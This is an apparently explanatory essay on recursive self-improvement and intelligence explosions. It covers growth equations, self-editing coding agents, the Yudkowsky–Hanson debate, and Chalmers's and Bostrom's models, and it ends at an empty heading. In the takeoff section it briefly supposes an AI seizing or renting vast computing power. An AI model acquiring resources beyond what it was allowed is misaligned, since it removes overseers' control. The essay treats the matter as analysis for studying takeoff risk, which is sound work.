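# Returns per improvement cycle: when recursive self-improvement becomes explosive

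## What a cycle, a return and an explosion are

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps to build a better AI system, which then takes over some or all of the work of building the next one. The statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known version of the idea in 1965. He argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) interprets this argument as a chain in which each system creates a successor that is better than itself at AI research and at other things.

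A chain of improvements does not guarantee an explosion, because later rounds may take more effort and yield less. A common test is whether every round yields at least as much gain per unit of effort as the one before; if so, the process is considered explosive. However, people who apply this test can mean quite different things by "gain" and "explosion".

In an improvement cycle, a system produces an improvement, and the improved system then takes over the work of improving. The cycle time is how long this takes. The return per cycle is the capability gained in one cycle divided by the effort spent in it. Effort may mean researcher hours, money, attempts, or compute (the processing that computer chips carry out).

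### Two examples of a cycle

The smallest working examples of recursive self-improvement are agents that edit their own software. A language model by itself only produces text. Programmers turn it into an agent by adding a scaffold, which is the code, prompts and tools that let the model open files, run programs and check results. The scaffold is software, so an agent that can program can rewrite it.

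Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built such a system. It keeps an archive of agents, which starts with one. In each cycle, a selection program picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at a set of programming tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. This produces a new agent, which then attempts the same tasks. If the new agent runs and can still edit a codebase, it joins the archive and may later become a parent.

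After 80 of these iterations, the score on SWE-bench, which tests agents on repairing real faults in open-source software, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. The language model stayed the same throughout, so the gain came from the scaffold, for instance better tools for editing files. Because parents can come from anywhere in the archive, the 80 iterations form a branching tree, and the best agent may have fewer than 80 ancestors. One therefore has to decide whether an iteration or a generation counts as the cycle.

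*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the language model's parameters and Σ is the scaffold. A cycle keeps θ fixed and replaces Σ<sub>t</sub> with Σ<sub>t+1</sub>, and the new agent becomes the basis for the next change. The paper's system writes several alternative changes to the same parent, inspects the code and combines the changes that fit together, without scoring any of the candidates on programming tasks. Its score rose from 60.0 to 85.6 per cent on 60 tasks from a different test, SWE-bench Pro.

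In agents of this kind, the current agent improves its own code. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, calls such an update self-referential. Zhang and colleagues assume that the agent also gets better at improving itself, because the scores measure programming and rewriting its own code is a programming task. The agent can't change the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, so part of the improvement process stays fixed.

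The larger example is a laboratory whose current model helps to produce the next one. In this cycle, the model writes code and runs experiments, the staff decide which results to use, and the laboratory trains a successor, which then helps to build the one after that. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged there in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. With every release, Anthropic also asks the new model to make a program that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

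Anthropic reported these figures about itself, and they cover only parts of the cycle. The speed test has a fixed goal and a clear score, but people at Anthropic still choose most of the problems and judge which results to trust. We therefore can't calculate the return per cycle for the whole laboratory from a fiftyfold speed-up on one small program. We would need to know how much better the next model became and how much staff time and compute went into it.

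An agent can redesign a scaffold within seconds or minutes, while training a leading model can take three months or more. Ord expects the gains from redesigning the scaffold alone to run out early, since the scaffold is only a small part of what makes a system good at AI research.

### What "recursive" means

The word "recursive" means only that the output of a process returns to it as an input. Many older technologies meet that description. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give the example of computer chips, which run the software that engineers use to design better chips. They think AI may differ because, as AI systems replace people in more research tasks, each advance speeds up a larger part of the process that leads to the next.

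A loop can be recursive and still produce little improvement overall. Suppose the first improvement makes a system 10 per cent better, and each later gain is one tenth of the previous one. The next gains are 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent, and the total never gets much past 11 per cent. Each improvement still contributes to another, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats as the defining feature of recursion. It also cautions that growing AI participation in research does not by itself demonstrate sustained improvement.

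Writers on AI have nevertheless given the term stronger meanings. Anthropic reserves "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Ord applies it to everything from a laboratory where people do almost all the work to one where they do none, and includes cases in which the gains soon die out. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list these conflicting uses and choose a different criterion, which is whether the growth rate of AI capability would keep rising with no increase in outside inputs such as people and chips. A laboratory that automated all of its research could still fail that test if new ideas became harder to find faster than its AI researchers improved. They think Good's "unquestionably" is wrong for the same reason.

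### Three kinds of explosive growth

People call at least three patterns explosive. In the mildest, capability grows by the same large percentage every year. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026 better algorithms cut the computation needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700. Spread evenly, that is a factor of about 2.5 a year, which would be very fast for most industries. But the number of researchers and the supply of chips also grew over those years, so the pace alone does not show what a loop could do without that growth. Burtsev (2026) makes the general point in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that gains amplify themselves. More staff and compute can produce fast progress even when the loop is weak, and a strong loop may at first run too slowly for anyone to notice.

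The second pattern is self-sustaining acceleration, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising even though no outside input grows. The third is a finite-time singularity, in which the modeled quantity reaches infinity at a definite date.

One equation shows how these patterns are related:

dA/dt = kA<sup>p</sup>

Here A is the level of capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k is a positive constant that scales that speed. The exponent p determines how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. (Ord writes p as r, but Chan and colleagues use r for another quantity.) Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, kA<sup>p−1</sup>. If p is below 1, this rate falls as A rises. If p equals 1, it stays at k, so growth is exponential. If p is above 1, it rises with A.

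Economists would call p an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1 per cent change in an input. A square room with sides 1 per cent longer needs about 2 per cent more tiles, so the elasticity of tiles with respect to side length is 2. In the equation, a system that is 1 per cent more capable improves about p per cent faster. Cunningham and colleagues add up all the routes by which a higher level of technology affects the speed of further progress, holding outside inputs constant. Their three regimes correspond to a total elasticity below, at or above 1.

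The table below gives the curves in numbers. Every row starts at 100 and reaches 200 after two years.

| Speed of improvement proportional to | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 3.5 | Year 3.9 | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a constant (p = 0) | 150 | 200 | 250 | 275 | 295 | falls |
| √A (p = ½) | 146 | 200 | 263 | 298 | 327 | falls |
| A (p = 1) | 141 | 200 | 283 | 336 | 386 | constant |
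| A log A | 140 | 200 | 294 | 360 | 425 | rises |
| A² (p = 2) | 133 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 4,000 | rises, infinite at year 4 |

The last row follows the same timetable as a thought experiment that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985 and that Ord retells. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. Because they run on those computers, they then work twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then half a year, and so on. The infinite series 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to 4, so the model gives no finite speed at the end of the fourth year. For any p, each doubling takes 2<sup>1−p</sup> times as long as the one before. At p = ½ that factor is about 1.41, so the doublings slow down. The curve still rises without limit, though Cunningham and colleagues' label for everything below 1, "fizzling out", can obscure this.

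In this equation, acceleration and a singularity both occur when p exceeds 1, but Ord shows that growth in general can accelerate without reaching a singularity. In the fourth row of the table, the growth rate rises forever, and the total after 20 years is roughly 130 million, against about 100,000 for the exponential, but it never becomes infinite. A singularity also requires infinitely many cycles to fit into a finite time, which is impossible if cycles have a minimum length. Evidence of acceleration is therefore not enough to establish a singularity. Ord gives the simple example of monthly growth of 10, then 20, then 30 per cent, and so on, which is faster than any exponential but has no vertical asymptote.

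Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects literal infinity. A curve that heads for infinity may still describe a real process well until the process nears a limit on capability or on the speed of a cycle. Cunningham and colleagues also allow for "growth spurts", in which the elasticity exceeds 1 for a while and then drops.

The phrase "intelligence explosion" covers more than one of these patterns. Cunningham and colleagues define it as capability going to infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues mean a dramatic speed-up that packs years of advances into months or less. They treat self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for such an explosion when it comes from software alone, but acknowledge that there is not yet a precise test for it. Even the mildest pattern can matter a lot. Ord points out that a simple tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of ordinary progress every year without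 changing the shape of the curve.

### Equal gains in points or in per cent

The criterion of equal or greater gains per unit of effort is meant to exclude diminishing returns, where each additional unit of effort brings a smaller gain. Someone picking apples might fill the first basket from the low branches in ten minutes. The second takes a ladder and twenty minutes, and the third may take an hour. The falling return is easy to see because the baskets are equal. Capability has no such standard unit, so whether its returns are diminishing depends on how it is measured.

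Take a system whose capability over three cycles goes 100, 110, 120, 130, with the same effort and the same time spent on each cycle. It gains 10 points every time, so its returns look constant. As percentages of the level already reached, the gains are 10, 9.1 and 8.3, and its returns are falling. Other sequences with the same first step behave differently:

| Capability | Gains in points | Gains in per cent | Curve |
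|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 110, 120, 130 | 10, 10, 10 | 10, 9.1, 8.3 | straight line (p = 0) |
| 100, 110, 120.5, 131.4 | 10, 10.5, 11.0 | 10, 9.5, 9.1 | slower than exponential (p = ½) |
| 100, 110, 121, 133.1 | 10, 11, 12.1 | 10, 10, 10 | exponential (p = 1) |
| 100, 110, 122.2, 137.5 | 10, 12.2, 15.3 | 10, 11.1, 12.5 | accelerating (p = 2) |

All four sequences satisfy the criterion if gains are measured in points, including the straight line, which nobody would call an explosion. If gains are measured in per cent, the first two fail. The exponential still passes because the criterion allows equal gains, but its growth rate never rises. Only the last sequence accelerates in Cunningham and colleagues' sense. To pick out self-sustaining acceleration, the criterion must therefore require rising proportional gains and specify the scale on which capability is measured, since a change of scale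 can turn one row of the table into another.

Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, proposes a similar criterion: each system in a sequence must help to build a next system that needs less work for another advance of similar size, or that gets a bigger advance out of the same resources. Sunehag notes that progress can speed up in calendar time even when that condition fails, because the total amount of work may grow. Suppose that 100 hours of work by AI agents yield a gain of 10 per cent in one cycle and only 8 per cent in the next. If the improved agents need half as much computing power per hour, the same chips can supply 200 hours, and the second cycle could yield about 16 per cent. Growth has then accelerated without any new chips or people, even though the return per unit of effort, measured here in hours of agent work, has fallen.

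## Returns on cognitive reinvestment: the Yudkowsky–Hanson debate and its successors

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about intelligence explosions in a long exchange of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI that improves itself within weeks or hours until it is far more capable than anything else. Yudkowsky thought such an event likely. He wrote that most critics doubted it would be fast, whereas Hanson doubted it would be local, with a single project pulling away from everyone else. Hanson had predicted that machine intelligence could shorten the world economy's doubling time to between a month and a year. Both therefore expected very fast growth but disagreed about how much of the gain one AI could feed back into itself.

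### An optimiser that rewrites itself

Yudkowsky treats both intelligence and natural selection as optimisation, a search that finds rare good designs among a vast number of bad ones. In his account of history, the search process hardly ever changed while its products kept improving. Natural selection produced brains, but the brains did not alter how natural selection works. People then produced science and machinery with brains they could not redesign. He counts sex and science among the few exceptions, because each changed the search process.

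An AI that could rewrite its own reasoning and learning algorithms would have no such fixed part. If it found a better way to store and retrieve memories, it would use that method in all its later work, including its next attempt to redesign itself.

Yudkowsky illustrates the effect with a bond that pays $10 a year. If the owner spends the interest, the total received rises in a straight line, y = mt. If the owner buys more bonds with it, the total grows at a rate proportional to its size, dy/dt = my, so growth is exponential. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, one of the 2008 posts, he generalizes this by replacing a curve y = F(t) with dy/dt = F(y), which he calls folding the curve in on itself.

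A single reinvestment is not enough to produce explosive growth. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can speed up its own code once, perhaps by 50 per cent, but then cannot improve it further. EURISKO, an early AI program that modified its own problem-solving rules, improved itself for a few rounds before it stalled. By Yudkowsky's standard, the self-improvement loop in Zhang and colleagues' self-editing agents includes only part of the optimiser.

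### The chain reaction

Yudkowsky's post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) compares self-improvement with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction. Physicists led by Enrico Fermi produced it in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite in a squash court at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further splits that one split causes. It is unrelated to the constant k in the growth equation above.

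If k is below 1, every chain dies out. At k = 0.9994, one split leads to an average of about 1,700 in all before the chain ends. If k is above 1, the number of neutrons grows exponentially. Fermi calculated that the pile would cross the threshold between layers 56 and 57. It reached k = 1.0006, only 0.0012 higher than in the example above, and its output doubled every two minutes until he shut it down after 28 minutes.

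For AI, the corresponding number would be how many further improvements of similar size one improvement leads to. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the comparison is loose. A neutron does the same thing every time, but a programmer can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so k could only be an average over dissimilar improvements. A reader commented that Fermi had a precise model and confirmed its prediction by experiment, while Yudkowsky had not produced such a model.

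The speed of growth also depends on the cycle time. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) explains that about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons in the nuclear pile were released late, as the products of the first splits decayed. Without them, the multiplication factor k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. Each doubling took two minutes because the reaction depended on these late neutrons. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached k = 1.0006, each doubling would have taken a tenth of a second. The shorter cycle would have made growth 1,200 times faster with the same k.

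### Is a moderate outcome a narrow target?

In *Hard Takeoff*, another of the 2008 posts, Yudkowsky argues that a loop of this kind should either stall quickly or explode. A smooth, moderate takeoff would require "an exactly right law of diminishing returns", which he thinks unlikely. His main evidence is that natural selection, working at a roughly constant rate, improved brains at a steady or slightly rising pace, and that human brains, which stayed roughly constant, then improved technology exponentially or faster. He sees no reason for the pace to stay moderate once an optimiser's products start to improve the optimiser.

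One can test the claim by working out what different return curves produce. Let w be the total research work done so far. A fixed human staff adds to w at a constant rate, whereas an AI that does the research itself adds to w at a rate proportional to its capability.

| Capability after w units of work | With a fixed staff | With the AI doing the work |
|---|---|---|
| log w | rises ever more slowly | rises only slightly faster than with the staff |
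| √w | rises ever more slowly | straight line |
| w | straight line | exponential |
| w² | rises with the square of time | infinite at a finite date |
| e<sup>w</sup> | exponential | infinite at a finite date |

Logarithmic returns come close to a fizzle, and the curves in the last two rows lead to explosive growth. But every curve between √w and w gives growth between linear and exponential. That range is broad, so moderate growth does not require a finely tuned return curve.

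Yudkowsky's historical argument puts AI in the last row. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes exponential progress by human engineers. If that progress came from a constant amount of work per year, computers that did the research would follow the last row. But if the work per year also grew exponentially, √w, w and w² would all have produced exponential progress, so we could not tell from the historical record which one is right. Yudkowsky mentions this possibility himself in a reply to Hanson, suggesting that the chip maker Intel may spend whatever it takes to achieve the next proportional improvement.

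One reader raised a different objection, that the growth rate m in Yudkowsky's equation can take any value and no special value separates slow from fast. An exponential can double every week or every fifty years. Another reader asked how Yudkowsky could call the moderate case unlikely if, as he admitted, nobody could predict the trajectory mathematically. He answered that one can estimate the size of a target without knowing where a projectile will land. The target he called narrow was the range of speeds that people would experience as neither stagnant nor explosive.

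This claim is more defensible than the one about curves, but it depends on how likely the various speeds are, and Yudkowsky gave no probabilities. The commenter also observed that AI would start out on a human timescale, because people would do the early work and the human economy would still have to make the parts. That makes a moderate speed more likely at the beginning than it would be if the speed were drawn at random from all possible speeds. With Fermi's pile, people hit a narrow target on purpose. Delayed neutrons kept growth slow only while k was between 1 and about 1.006, and Fermi's team stayed within that range because they understood the process and had a control rod.

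### Hanson's reply: many small pieces

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which owns a set of tools that help improve one another and plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success. Tools had always helped to make other tools, and he argued that these bursts of mutual improvement usually ran out quickly and that no more than three in human history had been large and long enough to substantially change the growth rate of the world economy.

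The closest real case Hanson knew was the work of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in public. Engelbart had picked the most powerful invention of the century and understood early what its tools would look like, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. The tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

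Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart's return was low but explained it differently. He argued that better computer tools made the engineers only slightly faster, so there was little to reinvest. Engelbart's failure fits both explanations. Telling them apart would require a case in which the optimiser could also redesign itself, and nobody had one in 2008.

Hanson also said that the best competitor's lead over the others shrinks when information leaks, when competitors use common standards and when they need supplies from each other. He thought farming and industry had produced less unequal outcomes than earlier transitions mainly because information had become harder to keep secret.

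When improvements leak between projects, progress can sustain itself worldwide even if no single project could sustain it alone. For example, if each improvement leads to 1.2 further improvements worldwide, but only 0.3 of them occur in the project that made it, world progress continues, while that project would soon stall on its own. Hanson's scenario of fast but widely spread growth fits this pattern. Yudkowsky's scenario requires each improvement to lead to more than one further improvement within the same project.

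Hanson then tested Yudkowsky's account against the historical record. If changes to the optimiser matter most, he reasoned, the greatest accelerations should coincide with them. But the arrival of humans, farming and industry had increased growth rates by similar amounts, and he found it implausible that writing had caused farming. Yudkowsky replied that he had not intended to derive growth rates from the theory, and that Hanson was reading too much into it. Hanson asked why anyone should expect the next such change to bring an acceleration if past accelerations had no connection with such changes. He also pointed out that being able to change its own design would not give an AI the wisdom to make useful changes.

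### The 2013 report

A live debate at Jane Street Capital in June 2011 covered the same themes, according to LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Two years later Yudkowsky tried to turn the dispute into a research problem in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Its central quantity is the return on cognitive reinvestment. An AI invests in more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, then uses the cognitive labour it gains to produce larger, faster or better-designed minds. The question is whether such gains can keep producing further gains. The philosopher David Chalmers had asked a similar question with his "proportionality thesis", which concerns whether a more intelligent system can design a correspondingly more intelligent successor.

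Yudkowsky describes three positions by analogy with the pile. In the "intelligence fizzle", k is well below 1 because each equal step in performance takes exponentially more computing. An AI that spends w units of work on itself improves by only log w, and adding that improvement to w barely increases the next one. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the successive improvements are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915. On this view, millions of copies of a brilliant scientist would achieve little more than one.

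In the "intelligence combustion" scenario, k is slightly above 1, as the steady growth of the world economy suggests. AI gradually takes over more of the world's intellectual work, and each system contributes only a tiny share. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson but notes that Hanson had not confirmed it. In the "intelligence explosion" scenario, k is well above 1 and the cycles are short, because an AI can rewrite its software or rent more computers without waiting for new chip factories.

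Yudkowsky says that these are points on a spectrum that combines several independent variables. He chose economics over physics as a model because a rational agent looks for ways around an obstacle and spends its resources where the return is highest, whereas uranium does not push a control rod back out.

Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its assumed return curves and state which curves history had already ruled out. Someone who believes in logarithmic returns would have to explain why the evolution of human intelligence did not slow down dramatically, while someone who believes in rising returns would have to explain why self-optimising compilers stop improving after one round. A curve that fits only one of these cases would be rejected, so neither side could keep relying on a favourable analogy.

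### Brains, chess programs and Moore's law

The report lists hominid evolution, chess machines and Moore's law among the evidence people had cited on the question. Yudkowsky relies most on hominid evolution. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, not a hundred times. He infers that evolution, a blind search under constant selection pressure, did not meet diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence.

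This inference depends on steps that nobody has measured. The names of species do not mark equal gains in intelligence, so equal intervals between them don't establish constant returns. Selection for intelligence may also have become stronger over time, as Yudkowsky allows, in which case the effort was not constant. Engineers might use up the easiest improvements first and then slow down. Yudkowsky dismisses this as too convenient, since the slowdown would have to be just strong enough to offset the effect of recursion. The evidence from evolution does not rule it out, however, and he concedes that this evidence may not apply at all to an AI that people build.

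Yudkowsky cites commenter Michael Vassar's observation that people who keep studying chess seem to rise steadily in the rankings, while a search program needs exponentially more computing power to do the same. In his view, this is because a program such as Deep Blue examined moves by brute force, while the champion Garry Kasparov had learned the regularities of the game. He expects returns to improve as an AI comes to understand its problem better. For an AI whose understanding falls between Deep Blue's and Kasparov's, he supposes that 10,000 times the computing power might make it improve 10 times as fast. In *Why our universe has already had its one and only foom*, a critic draws the opposite lesson from chess programs. Each doubling of computing power adds about the same number of Elo points, the units of chess ratings, and the critic considers this a general rule about capability. Neither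 interpretation settles how well an AI can improve AI, because skill at chess does not help a program write a better chess program.

A reader had argued that Moore's law was already recursive because chip engineers use computers. Yudkowsky responded with a thought experiment in which the engineers had faster computers. He guessed that if Intel's engineers in 2008 had received computers from 2018, their next doubling would have taken about 17 months instead of 18. Ten years of such doublings make a computer about 100 times as fast, so by his estimate a hundredfold improvement would have sped up progress by only 6 per cent.

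Yudkowsky contrasted this with engineers who run on the chips they design, like the researchers in Solomonoff's thought experiment. Chips 64 times as fast would make them work 64 times as fast. He stressed that the second case was unrealistic and that he had no inside knowledge of Intel. Hanson objected that the model left out factors that even the simplest growth models include. He also asked where Yudkowsky drew the line between a "tremendous" influence and a fractional one, and he did not see how a definition from a very simple model could apply to realistic ones. The test is still useful because it distinguishes a strong feedback loop from fast progress with some other cause.

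### Uneven returns and gradual takeoff

Using a single value of k implies that returns stay constant as capability rises, but they may change. *Why AI may not foom*, a critical post from 2013, argues that a program at 25 per cent of the best possible efficiency can double its efficiency only twice. Choosing the right general algorithm brings the largest gain, and later adjustments bring less. How soon this limit matters depends on how far current programs are from the best possible ones. A program at 0.01 per cent efficiency could double its efficiency 13 times.

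Yudkowsky had made a related point in 2008, which he called "roughness". A long run of easy improvements may lead to a region of hard ones, or the reverse. This weakens predictions on both sides, because a system that improves itself rapidly may stall at the next level, and one that has stalled may start again once it gets more hardware, just as adding uranium bricks can push a nuclear pile past its critical threshold.

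The essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents the AI researcher Paul Christiano as Hanson's successor on the gradualist side. Hanson had expected the first human-level AIs to be emulations of scanned brains, but machine learning has advanced much faster than brain emulation. In his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano argued that someone will build an AI that is mediocre at improving AI before anyone builds one that is excellent at it, and that the mediocre one will already speed up progress. He proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year. Even this "slow" takeoff would be far faster than any economic growth in history. He and Yudkowsky later debated the question directly.

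The chain reaction offers some support for Christiano. While k was below 1, the neutron level rose each time Fermi's team pulled the rod further out, then settled at a higher level. If each improvement leads to another half as large (k = 0.5), the total gain is twice the original. At 0.9 it is ten times the original, and at 0.99 a hundred times. If k rose slowly in an AI, the effects should therefore grow before k reached 1. A sudden jump in k could skip these signs, which is why Yudkowsky emphasised the possibility that an AI might seize or rent thousands of times more computing power at once. The dispute depends largely on whether k would rise in small steps or large ones.

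World output is an imperfect measure of returns on cognitive reinvestment. According to the essay on the exchange between Yudkowsky and Hanson, it works only if one can put a dollar value on technologies that AIs make for their own purposes. World output also depends on both the returns and the amount of money and labour that people invest.

The debate produced no measured value of k for any AI system, and nobody had tested how changing an AI's capability affected the speed at which it improved itself. The debaters also relied on historical analogy to judge how much of the gain stays within one project. In 2008 Yudkowsky remarked that economists rarely count how many discoveries it takes to produce a new one, because discoveries differ too much to add together. Readers referred him to endogenous growth theory, the branch of economics that models where new ideas come from.

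## Proportionality and recalcitrance

Philosophers have stated the condition for an intelligence explosion in two well-known ways. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, compares each AI with the successor it can design. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, compares the effort put into a system with the difficulty of improving it.

### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. He argues that AI will lead to AI+, and AI+ to AI++, unless a "defeater" stops the systems from using their abilities. A defeater could be a war, a ban on the research or an AI's unwillingness to build a successor.

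Chalmers bases the step from AI+ to AI++ on Good's idea. The first AI+, AI<sub>1</sub>, is more intelligent than its creator, AI<sub>0</sub>, by a margin δ. If every system can build another that is more intelligent than itself by at least δ, the sequence continues until it reaches AI++. To justify that premise, Chalmers needs the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems".

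He also gives a more exact version, in which G measures some ability and G′ is the highest G of any system that a given system could create. He assumes that people can build a system with a higher G than their own, and that whenever one system has a higher G than another, its G′ is higher by at least the same ratio. If AI<sub>1</sub> is 10 per cent better than its creator, it can therefore build an AI<sub>2</sub> at least 10 per cent better than itself, and so on. After n generations G has grown by a factor of at least 1.1<sup>n</sup>, which passes 100 at the 49th generation.

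A 1 per cent increase in G must raise G′ by at least 1 per cent, which is an elasticity of at least 1. Each proportional gain must lead to another at least as large, so k in the chain reaction must be at least 1.

G can be a capacity other than intelligence. Chalmers suggests programming ability, which avoids the dispute over whether intelligence is a single measurable thing. But then someone has to show that the abilities people care about would improve along with it. A system could get better and better at writing programs that write programs while improving little at science. Chalmers regards the strength of such correlations as an open question.

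Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his argument. A 10 per cent increase in intelligence might be followed by an increase of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, in which case the total gain would never exceed about 21 per cent. He replies that a 10 per cent increase would more probably bring breakthroughs and a larger gain in the next generation. He cites the relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person, which made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. He adds that even a limited increase in intelligence would have some of the effects of an explosion if speed also increased greatly.

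Chalmers also weakens the thesis so that it need not hold forever or for every possible system. It could hold for only one type of AI and only, say, 100 generations, if 100 increases of size δ are enough to reach superintelligence. He concedes that the argument depends on the measure of intelligence, since it would fail on a suitably rescaled measure, and restricts it to measures that fit our intuitions about intelligence.

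### Generations and years

The proportionality thesis counts generations without saying how long they take. Suppose that every generation brings a gain of 10 per cent and that the first takes one year. The time needed for 49 generations then depends entirely on how the later ones compare:

| Length of each later generation | Time for 49 generations | Capability over time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent longer than the one before | 1,057 years | straight line |
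| one year | 49 years | exponential |
| shorter than the one before by a factor of 1.1 | 10.9 years | infinite after 11 years |

All three cases satisfy the thesis. Only the last is self-sustaining acceleration, and the first would look like ordinary steady progress.

Chalmers recognises the gap and adds a premise to conclude that AI++ will follow soon after AI+: AI+ systems will run on much faster hardware than human brains. This would shorten the wait, but a fixed speedup shortens every generation by the same factor, so growth remains exponential. Acceleration requires each generation to be faster than the last. Chalmers treats such a "speed explosion" as logically independent of an intelligence explosion. He combines the two by supposing that each new machine in Solomonoff's four-year timetable is 10 per cent more intelligent as well as twice as fast.

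### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom includes time from the start. He writes the rate at which a system's intelligence increases as

dI/dt = O/R

where I is intelligence, O is optimisation power and R is recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort a unit of improvement takes. Bostrom calls the equation merely qualitative until someone specifies how to measure these quantities.

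Optimisation power comes from the system itself, the project building it and the rest of the world. At first the system contributes little. Bostrom defines the "crossover" as the point at which it contributes more than the other two combined. From then on, an increase in the system's intelligence brings a roughly proportional increase in the effort going into the next improvement.

If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence rises in a straight line while a fixed human team does all the work, because O and R are both constant. Once the system does nearly all the work and devotes all its intelligence to it, O equals I. The equation becomes dI/dt = I/R, so intelligence grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time of about 0.69R. Bostrom thinks this doubling time could be seconds in some scenarios.

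For falling recalcitrance, Bostrom uses R = 1/I, so a system that is twice as intelligent takes half as much effort to improve by another unit. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* describes how this would look before takeoff: a fixed team with a constant budget works on a system that always takes the same time to double. Bostrom sets that time at 18 months, roughly in line with Moore's law and advances in software. If c is the constant effort from outside, the equation after the crossover is

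dI/dt = (c + I)I

At the crossover I equals c, so total effort is twice what the outside team supplies. The next three doublings take about 7.5, 4.7 and 2.7 months. Intelligence has grown a thousandfold just before 18 months have passed, and it becomes infinite at 18 months. The outside team alone would have achieved a single doubling in that time. Bostrom offers this as an illustration and expects physical limits to prevent infinite growth.

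If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, R = I and the system's growing ability cancels the growing difficulty, so dI/dt = 1 and intelligence grows linearly. If recalcitrance rises with the square of intelligence, improvement keeps slowing down.

### The general rule

These cases follow from one rule. Let optimisation power grow as I<sup>p</sup> and recalcitrance as I<sup>q</sup>. Apart from a constant factor,

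dI/dt = I<sup>p</sup>/I<sup>q</sup> = I<sup>p−q</sup>

This is the earlier growth equation with p − q as the exponent instead of p, so the percentage growth rate rises only if p − q is greater than 1. When optimisation power is proportional to intelligence, p equals 1, and constant recalcitrance is the boundary between a rising and a falling percentage growth rate.

The next table assumes p = 1 and a system that starts at I = 1. One unit of time is how long the system would take to double if it kept improving at its starting speed.

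| Recalcitrance | p − q | Time to a thousandfold gain | Proportional growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/I | 2 | 0.999 | rises, infinite at time 1 |
| constant | 1 | 6.9 | constant |
| I<sup>0.1</sup> | 0.9 | 10 | falls |
| √I | 0.5 | 61 | falls |
| I | 0 | 999 | falls |
| I² | −1 | 500,000 | falls |

Bostrom writes that a fast takeoff is possible even if recalcitrance increases slightly, and the third row shows why. With R = I<sup>0.1</sup>, growth is no longer explosive in the strict sense, but a thousandfold gain takes only about 45 per cent longer than with constant recalcitrance. If the unit of time were a month, that gain would take ten months. We can use the rule to tell whether growth accelerates, but the speed of growth in calendar time also depends on the constant factor that the rule leaves out.

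Setting p equal to 1 is also an assumption. A commenter on *Rebooting the Singularity*, a defence of the singularity hypothesis co-written by Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, objected that running two AI systems in parallel is not like hiring two researchers, because people bring different training and ideas while the copies are identical. If I measures how many copies a project can run and research power grows only as √I, then p is ½, and growth accelerates only if recalcitrance falls faster than 1/√I. The objection is weaker if the improved systems are also better researchers individually.

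### Reasons to expect low recalcitrance

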